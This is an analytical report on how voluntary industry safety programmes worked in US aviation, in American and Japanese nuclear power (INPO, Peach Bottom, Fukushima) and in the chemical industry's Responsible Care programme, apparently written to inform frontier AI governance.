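The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a voluntary partnership of American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. It grew out of the 1996 crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, which killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

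CAST's members study past accidents and break each one into a chain of events, such as a misread altitude, a missing warning and a late response. They then list measures that could have broken the chain and estimate each one's risk reduction, feasibility and cost. The members agree on a package of measures and carry it out in their own organisations, and CAST monitors whether the risk falls. An early priority was preventing accidents in which crews unintentionally flew working aircraft into the ground.

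CAST and the FAA report that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) calls industry consortia key to improving aviation safety. It is unclear, however, how much of the fall was due to CAST.

One reason for doubt is that the effort began after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway. Aircraft were also getting better, and some of CAST's measures became mandatory. In 2000, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead, with a 2005 deadline for existing aircraft. CAST had identified the same equipment as one of the best ways to save lives, but even airlines that disagreed had to install it.

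Suppose the risk fell from 100 to 17, and that new aircraft and legal requirements alone would have brought it down to 50. CAST would then deserve credit for 33 of the 83 points, or about 40%. Nobody knows how far the risk would actually have fallen without CAST. There is good reason to think CAST caused some of the drop, since it targeted specific kinds of crash and the most common kinds became much rarer. But the 83% figure measures the whole drop while CAST existed, so CAST's own contribution must be smaller.

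CAST's task was also easy in one respect, because no airline gains a competitive advantage from crashing into terrain, and a warning system that works for one airline also works for its rivals. Members had to agree on priorities and pay for equipment, but they did not have to give up a product that a competitor was about to sell.

### Why pilots and airlines report their mistakes

CAST needs information about near misses because there are too few crashes to learn from. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and 92 people died. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

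The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. The FAA chose NASA because NASA has no power to punish anyone. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually imposes no penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

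Airlines later added their own programmes. In some, the airline, the union and the FAA review employees' reports together. In others, the airline analyses flight-recorder data to find problems such as a runway where crews repeatedly approach too fast. Since 2007 many airlines have pooled such data through a system run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry but can't see a named rival's results. American law also limits the public release of safety data that airlines submit voluntarily.

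An airline that shares data therefore risks little and learns from thousands of flights it didn't operate. Its rivals learn too, but this hardly hurts the airline, because a crash at any airline frightens passengers away from all of them.

Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anybody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, found records of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but left the helicopter route in place.

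Confidential reporting also does little to stop a manufacturer from deliberately concealing or playing down a hazard. It protects people who make honest mistakes and want to help others avoid them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus that included the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. Within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead, which would be quicker and cheaper.

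The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, which gave it a reason to make MCAS look unremarkable.

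American certification rules tie the required safeguards to the severity of a failure. According to Behrens and Özcan, the most serious system failures must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. FAA guidance allows a failure classed as "major" to occur up to once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often. It also rules out designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe. The safeguards required therefore depend heavily on who classifies the failure and on what assumptions.

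Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing did not pass this finding to the FAA. During development, Boeing also increased the tail movement MCAS could command at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

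The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is old and hard to avoid, since manufacturers know their designs best and the FAA has too few engineers. But these employees depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

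Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The official inquiries agreed that the hazard assessments were inadequate but emphasised different causes. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS was unsound, because Boeing had tested their reactions without the many other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A month later, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The House committee went further and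 blamed commercial pressure and concealment at Boeing, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

The FAA, not Boeing, set the safety threshold, and it had the force of law. But Boeing had an advantage because it controlled much of the evidence about whether its design met the threshold. This under-measurement happened in an industry with audits, confidential reporting and a regulator that could have refused to certify the aircraft.

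### Which means did the work?

Governments elsewhere had largely accepted the FAA's certification of the MAX, as the system of mutual recognition encourages, but they stopped after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA was still defending the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. The EU's regulator then insisted on its own review of the design and cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Boeing lost billions of dollars while it could not deliver the MAX.

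Japan had also used its legal control over entry against Thai airlines, and this power best explains why governments take ICAO's standards seriously. Governments could learn from audits whom to distrust, then penalize them by restricting entry. The airlines' own audit has some of the same force because commercial partners can also refuse to deal with a carrier.

CAST and the reporting systems found dangers that everyone wanted to remove. They spread the remedies, often faster than a regulator could have written rules, and probably saved many lives. But they never had to persuade a manufacturer to hold back an aircraft while its main competitor was taking its customers.

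## Why did voluntary standards work in American nuclear power and fail at Fukushima?

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obey strict regulation, and American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits the resulting self-regulation with transforming the safety of American plants. Unlike CAST in aviation, INPO had to deal with a member that resisted it for years.

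In 2008, engineers at Japan's largest utility, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO asked for more research. It had still not strengthened the plant's defences in March 2011, when a tsunami almost as high as its engineers had calculated flooded the buildings and three reactors melted down.

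### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The process takes five to six weeks, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 spends the first two weeks studying the plant's data. A third of the team are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other companies who join for that visit only.

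The team then spends two weeks at the plant. Its members watch operators handle simulated emergencies, observe maintenance and look for habits that could lead to an accident. They compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives. During a 1985 visit to the Peach Bottom plant, for example, the objective was that managers should monitor and improve the plant's activities. The evaluators found that managers spent too little time watching and coaching their staff, and recommended that managers observe the work more often, according to field notes that Austin (1988) later sent to the NRC.

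At an exit meeting, the team gives the utility's chief executive a list of "areas for improvement", along with more subjective comments that it leaves out of the written report. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced), according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The utility replies with a plan for correcting each problem, and later teams check whether the plan worked.

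INPO originally circulated its reports throughout the industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that INPO was softening its criticism because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its former head James Ellis, quoted by Taylor and Wolak, believes this made discussions more candid. But the restriction also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out that INPO considers it dangerous.

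At an annual conference, INPO's president takes chief executives into a private room and shows them every plant's grade by name. One executive told Rees that this "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs". An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the problems on the spot. Around 2010, about 40% of the 66 sites had a 1, and only 10–15% had a 3 or 4.

A low grade also costs money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions. NEIL can see INPO's grades and charges plants with better grades less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its insurance. No utility has tried to leave. If a member ignores INPO's recommendations, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and finally suspend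 the member, though it has never needed to suspend one.

The NRC backs INPO's oversight. INPO notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, and must ensure that utilities report defects when federal rules require it. INPO's standards have legal force in one area, staff training. NRC rules require utilities to train their staff properly, and utilities meet this requirement through INPO's accreditation programme, which the NRC checks every year. A five-member board decides whether to renew each accreditation, and at least three of its members must come from outside the utilities, according to the American Nuclear Society.

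### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric operated Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer, John Austin, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work and that plant managers felt head office would not support them if they did.

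INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate sent another letter. In April 1986 he sent a team to check on progress and met Everett and Austin privately. In its evaluation that October, INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

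The NRC had no more success. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by numerous operator errors, according to a later NRC account. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November to express concern.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut the plant down. Operators had been sleeping in the control room for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. The company had hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 to help make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) confirms that the NRC received the information in March and verified it before issuing the order. The NRC no longer had "reasonable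 assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

Peach Bottom ran for almost 15 months after INPO had given it the lowest possible grade, so Pate's chronology does not support the National Commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. INPO had correctly concluded that the plant was badly managed, but its evaluators had apparently never caught the operators asleep, perhaps because operators have good reason to stay awake when they know inspectors are in the building.

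INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At Everett's request, it formed a panel of five industry advisers to help with the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate then bypassed the executives and briefed a special committee of the company's board. He told the directors that the plan might satisfy the NRC but its improvements were unlikely to last, because head office had not changed. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented further findings in October, Everett asked why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

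INPO also had trouble getting evidence. In December it asked to see the company's interviews about the sleeping operators, and the company refused. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. He could not legally enforce that right, but Austin eventually let one INPO manager read the documents at head office. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

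On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the board committee a 12-page letter. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that the company had punished staff at the plant but apparently nobody at head office. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman, all of whom could hurt the company. NEIL could reconsider its insurance, the co-owners were losing money on the idle plant, and the NRC would decide when the plant could reopen.

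Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He accepted responsibility for the company's failures but maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire as chief executive in April and named a new head of its nuclear operations, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). Everett kept a seat on the board.

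The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. It had proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, far more than the fine.

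INPO probably helped to remove the executives, though the NRC had also rejected the company's attempt to put most of the blame on the plant. Before the shutdown, the company had lost little by ignoring INPO. Afterwards it needed to restart its plant, and INPO could tell the directors and the NRC whether the company's managers were fit to run it.

### Did self-regulation make American plants safer?

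American plants became much safer and more reliable after INPO's creation. In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Industrial accident rates fell by a factor of seven. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) estimates that the average radiation dose among exposed workers fell by over 90% after Three Mile Island.

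These figures measure reliability and workers' health better than they measure the chance of a meltdown. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. The damage had been developing for years while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. INPO later treated the case as a failure of safety culture and had every American plant study it.

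Rees attributes the improvement to a sense of community among the utilities, which he says came to share standards of proper conduct and put pressure on those that fell short. Peach Bottom partly supports him, since executives from other companies pressed one of their own to change. But after Three Mile Island, the NRC also demanded better training, better control rooms and proper emergency plans, and it expanded its programme of permanent on-site inspectors. These reforms applied to the same plants at the same time as INPO's, so their effects are very hard to separate.

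The timing also suggests that INPO doesn't deserve most of the credit for the increase in output. The average plant ran at about 56% of maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, so most of the increase came in INPO's second decade. By then, as Taylor and Wolak describe, experienced companies were taking over plants from smaller ones, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. State regulators had begun to reward utilities for keeping their plants running, and new wholesale markets let some owners profit from every extra hour their plants ran. INPO may still have contributed, since training and management take years to improve.

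A statistical study cited by Taylor and Wolak found that the risk of unplanned outages fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, and that the plants with the worst records improved most. INPO concentrates on poor performers, so we would expect this pattern if it worked. But the NRC also paid special attention to bad plants, and plants with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to E&E News. Their result supports Rees, although a model can't entirely make up for the lack of plants outside INPO to compare with.

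American law gave utilities another reason to watch each other. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that Congress passed the act in 1957 to guarantee compensation after an accident while limiting what the industry would pay. Since the 1970s, the owners of all large reactors have been required to contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's own insurance. The maximum was about $166 million per reactor in 2024, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for another company's accident.

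This mutual liability fits Rees's title, but it doesn't by itself explain why the utilities created INPO. They already shared liability before Three Mile Island, though only up to $5 million per reactor, and had not set up anything like INPO. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what a company owes if it causes a very large accident, which weakens its reason to be careful.

The lack of competition probably mattered more. Most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a utility could teach another how to prevent a pump failure without losing customers to it. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists this among the reasons INPO is hard to copy, along with nearly identical technology and no trade secrets. Safety also tended to pay for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs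 roughly $10 million.

Safety and profit can still conflict, especially now that many plants sell into competitive markets. Taylor and Wolak give a variable cost of about $15 per megawatt-hour for a nuclear plant and a normal price of $50 to $60. The price reached $3,000 during a shortage in Texas in 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above its variable costs when the price is $55, and almost $3 million when it is $3,000. An operator who shuts down a reactor to check a worrying noise from a pump therefore gives up far more money during a shortage.

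INPO's position is also becoming less secure. E&E News reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Unlike the old utilities, these companies compete on their designs, and some will not talk to INPO without non-disclosure agreements, which it is now negotiating. Bowen and Ponangi (2026) report in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* that a participant in a meeting of former NRC officials said some startups disdained INPO.

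The NRC is meanwhile reducing its own supervision. Changes adopted in 2025 and 2026, together with others it has proposed, will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC argues that the plants' long record of good performance justifies the cuts. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But the plants achieved this record under both INPO and a strong regulator, so it is poor evidence of how well they would do with less regulation.

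### How high a wave did TEPCO expect?

When the Japanese government licensed Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, TEPCO was planning for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port. TEPCO cut a coastal bluff more than 30 metres high down to 10 metres and put the main buildings of the first four reactors on it. The seawater pumps that cooled the plant stood only 4 metres above the sea.

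In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional association with no legal power over utilities, published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers collect records of past tsunamis along the coast and build computer models of the earthquakes that caused them. They vary each earthquake's position, depth and angle, calculate the resulting waves at the plant, and plan for the highest. The method looked reasonably careful, since it typically gave waves about twice as high as those in the historical record. At Fukushima Daiichi it gave 5.7 metres. TEPCO raised some pump equipment and later updated the figure to 6.1 metres.

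The method was weak because it relied on known earthquakes. Historical records covered only a few centuries and contained no great tsunami from the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so engineers who used the method didn't assume one could start there. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the accident also criticised the method because power companies had paid for the research and employed many members of the committee that developed it.

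In July 2002, however, a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the probability within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

TEPCO tested this possibility in 2008, during a safety review that the regulator had ordered. Its engineers modelled the earthquake that caused a disastrous tsunami farther north in 1896 as if it had occurred in the trench off Fukushima. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. In June they presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and TEPCO kept using the old method in the meantime.

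TEPCO argued that the calculation was hypothetical because experts had not agreed on what kind of earthquake could occur off Fukushima. It was reasonable to ask a technical body for advice, but much harder to justify running the plant for years without any temporary protection while waiting for the answer. Watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have cost far less than a seawall.

A rough calculation shows that even a small chance of an accident would have justified building a seawall. Suppose the wall cost ¥50 billion and would have prevented an accident costing ¥20 trillion, roughly what the Japanese government later estimated. It would be worth building if the chance of the accident exceeded 0.25%. A company can't lose more than it owns, and TEPCO's net assets were about ¥2.5 trillion. But even if TEPCO ignored all losses beyond that, the threshold would be 2%, well below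 the panel's 6%.

TEPCO also had an immediate financial reason to avoid the question. An earthquake had closed its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in July 2007, and the company was losing money. In 2012 a reform group within TEPCO admitted that staff had feared new safety measures would suggest the existing plants were unsafe and lead to demands to shut them down.

At the meeting that Bowen and Ponangi summarise, one participant complained that TEPCO's engineers had known of the danger and that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had not acted. NISA learned of the 15.7-metre estimate only on 7 March 2011, but it had earlier warnings. In 2006 it took part in a study which found that a wave higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all power. In 2009 a geologist on a government panel asked why TEPCO had ignored a huge tsunami in the year 869. NISA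 still accepted TEPCO's interim safety review.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The tsunami reached 46 feet (about 14 metres), according to Ellis. It flooded most of the emergency generators, along with switchboards and batteries, and the operators could no longer cool the reactors properly.

The parliamentary inquiry called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and regulators. A separate government inquiry put more emphasis on a shared failure to prepare for events that seemed unlikely. The IAEA concluded in its 2015 report that people in Japan's nuclear industry had assumed their plants were too safe for an accident on this scale. It also criticised TEPCO for taking no additional precautions while the company continued to study its higher tsunami estimates.

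Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2025. Japan's Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable to evacuees. The majority thought a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and a different direction. That is a strong objection to the claim that a seawall would have saved the plant, but watertight rooms and spare power supplies might still have saved it.

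The operators of two neighbouring plants chose differently under the same rules. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant on ground almost 15 metres high, and a wave of about 13 metres did not reach its main buildings. At Tokai, the operator had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The wave exceeded the wall's old height but not its new one, and enough pumps survived to keep the reactor cool.

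### What could the international bodies do?

The IAEA published a guide to flood hazards in 2003, but it could not make TEPCO or the Japanese government follow it. Its review missions visited only at a government's invitation. Those that examined plants looked mostly at how staff ran them and did not recalculate how large a tsunami a plant should withstand. In 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulatory system and recommended that the government clarify NISA's role. The advice was useful because NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but it was not binding.

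The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, is legally binding. Governments that join it must assess the safety of their nuclear plants, make any necessary improvements, and effectively separate regulators from organisations that promote nuclear power. Every three years they report to one another and answer questions. The treaty has no penalty for a bad report and no inspectors to check whether a report is accurate. Other governments could have asked Japan about tsunamis, but they had no way to know about a calculation that TEPCO had not shown even to its own regulator.

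Foreign governments also had little to threaten Japan with, because a Japanese plant sold all its electricity in Japan. They had no power over it comparable to Japan's later ability to keep out new flights from Thailand.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was closer to INPO. Nuclear operators around the world founded it in 1989, after Chernobyl, to share experience and review each other's plants. Its reports were confidential, and before 2011 its reviewers focused on operations and paid little attention to whether a plant's original design was adequate. A WANO team could have found TEPCO's staff well trained and its pumps in good order without assessing the tsunami risk. WANO also lacked INPO's close ties to a mutual insurer and a demanding national regulator.

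### What changed after the accident?

Japan made its biggest changes through binding law. In 2012 it replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. From 2013, existing plants had to meet new earthquake and tsunami standards before they could restart. Utilities also set up the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modeled on INPO. TEPCO's failure hurt every Japanese utility with reactors. Japan took years to restart even a quarter of its fleet, according to a participant at the meeting of former NRC officials.

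WANO increased the frequency of its reviews to at least one every four years and extended them to emergency preparations and some aspects of design. INPO staff have since helped WANO monitor plants continuously between visits. The IAEA's director general proposed random safety checks in 2011, but governments would agree only to a plan that encouraged them to invite reviewers.

Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require governments to design new plants to prevent large releases of radiation, and to pursue the same aim when improving old ones. The United States and several other countries opposed an amendment, and in February 2015 governments instead adopted the nonbinding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It contains similar principles and calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and prompt "reasonably practicable" improvements. Governments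 agreed to discuss the declaration in their reports under the treaty, so a country that does nothing may face awkward questions but no penalty. The European Union had already made a similar requirement binding on its members in 2014.

### Why did the outcomes differ?

The conditions for restraint set out earlier fit the two cases as follows.

| Condition | Peach Bottom | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
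| The standard demands something costly | INPO wanted new managers and new habits | The engineers' method required only modest changes |
| Outsiders can discover the problem | INPO saw the decline, and outside engineers reported the sleeping | NISA saw the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the wave |
| Somebody can punish the company responsible | The NRC, the insurer and the co-owners could | NISA could, but it rarely challenged TEPCO |
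| The expected loss exceeds the gain | Only once the NRC had closed the plant | Executives did not treat the danger as likely enough |
| The company can't easily escape the standard | Leaving INPO would have put its insurance at risk | TEPCO could keep the old method during further study |
| The law can step in | The NRC ordered a shutdown | NISA had legal powers but did not require protection |

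Both companies belonged to an industry in which one accident could ruin everyone, and both had a regulator with legal powers. Neither a shared reputation nor formal legal oversight can therefore explain the different outcomes. In Japan, the technical standard did harm because TEPCO could cite it as a respectable reason to set aside a frightening result. The standard's method left out the most dangerous earthquake, so TEPCO underestimated the hazard by relying on it.

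The two regulators also responded differently to informants. At Peach Bottom, the General Electric engineers went to the NRC, which closed the plant within weeks. In 2000, an inspector who had worked for a General Electric company told Japanese officials that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at Fukushima Daiichi. The officials told TEPCO who he was, and the public did not learn about the falsification until 2002.

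## What did voluntary standards achieve where private firms competed?

Chemical manufacturers, oil companies and banks compete with one another, unlike the American utilities of the 1980s, and all three industries have relied on voluntary or non-binding standards to control serious risks. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Economists can therefore compare members with non-members.

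### Responsible Care

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to industry figures that King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The Bhopal disaster caused much of the decline. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that these codes appear only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

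In October 1989 the US chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to take part. The programme originally had six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, emergency planning and the handling of products after sale.

The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no standards for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive.

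The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. The association relied mainly on embarrassment and advice, which one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could find the slow ones and press them to improve.

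### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that plants must report to. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that amount.

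Responsible Care's members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, which is the opposite of the selection effect in the invented example of careful and careless firms. A simple comparison would therefore make the programme look worse than it was, so King and Lenox compared how quickly companies improved, adjusting for size, public visibility and how dirty they were at the start.

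Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, but members continued at the same pace.

King and Lenox also tried a stricter test, which compared each company with itself in and out of Responsible Care. The difference between members and non-members was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

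Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger data set of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to remove the selection effect altogether. They needed an instrumental variable, in this case something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were examining.

One instrument was regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. But pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change what Dow does at a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less when their owners have this extra reason to join, membership is probably the cause. Another instrument was whether the company had belonged to the trade association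 before Responsible Care existed.

One study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the data and method. In an earlier draft that covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Both the draft and the later version found that members did not cut their pollution more than comparable companies. The method also has a weakness, since Dow might use a technique it developed in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant. This is a lesser concern because it would tend to make members look cleaner, so it can't easily explain why they looked dirtier.

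King and Lenox suggest that a company might pollute more after promising to pollute less because membership can act as a "smoke screen". After a spill, a company with a poor record can point to the programme and say that it followed accepted practice. Campaigners and journalists may then concentrate on companies outside the programme, which would also explain why non-members improved faster.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

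The programme appears to have done much better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%, counting only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

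This estimate depends heavily on the correction for selection. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. Under their statistical model, members would have had 4.31 without Responsible Care, nearly four times the rate of non-members. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a very large difference to infer from a model.

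The instrument this time was the share of a company's toxic emissions that came under strict federal air pollution rules. Companies with a high share had to clean up anyway, so joining cost them less, and the rules had little to do with preventing explosions or falls. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a smaller estimated benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the number is very uncertain.

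Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation for why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit many of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company that emitted less of them often gained nothing.

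### What did outside auditors add?

By 2002, government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original requirements for members, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Members could no longer claim to be doing much more than the law required, and some were distancing themselves from the programme. The association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

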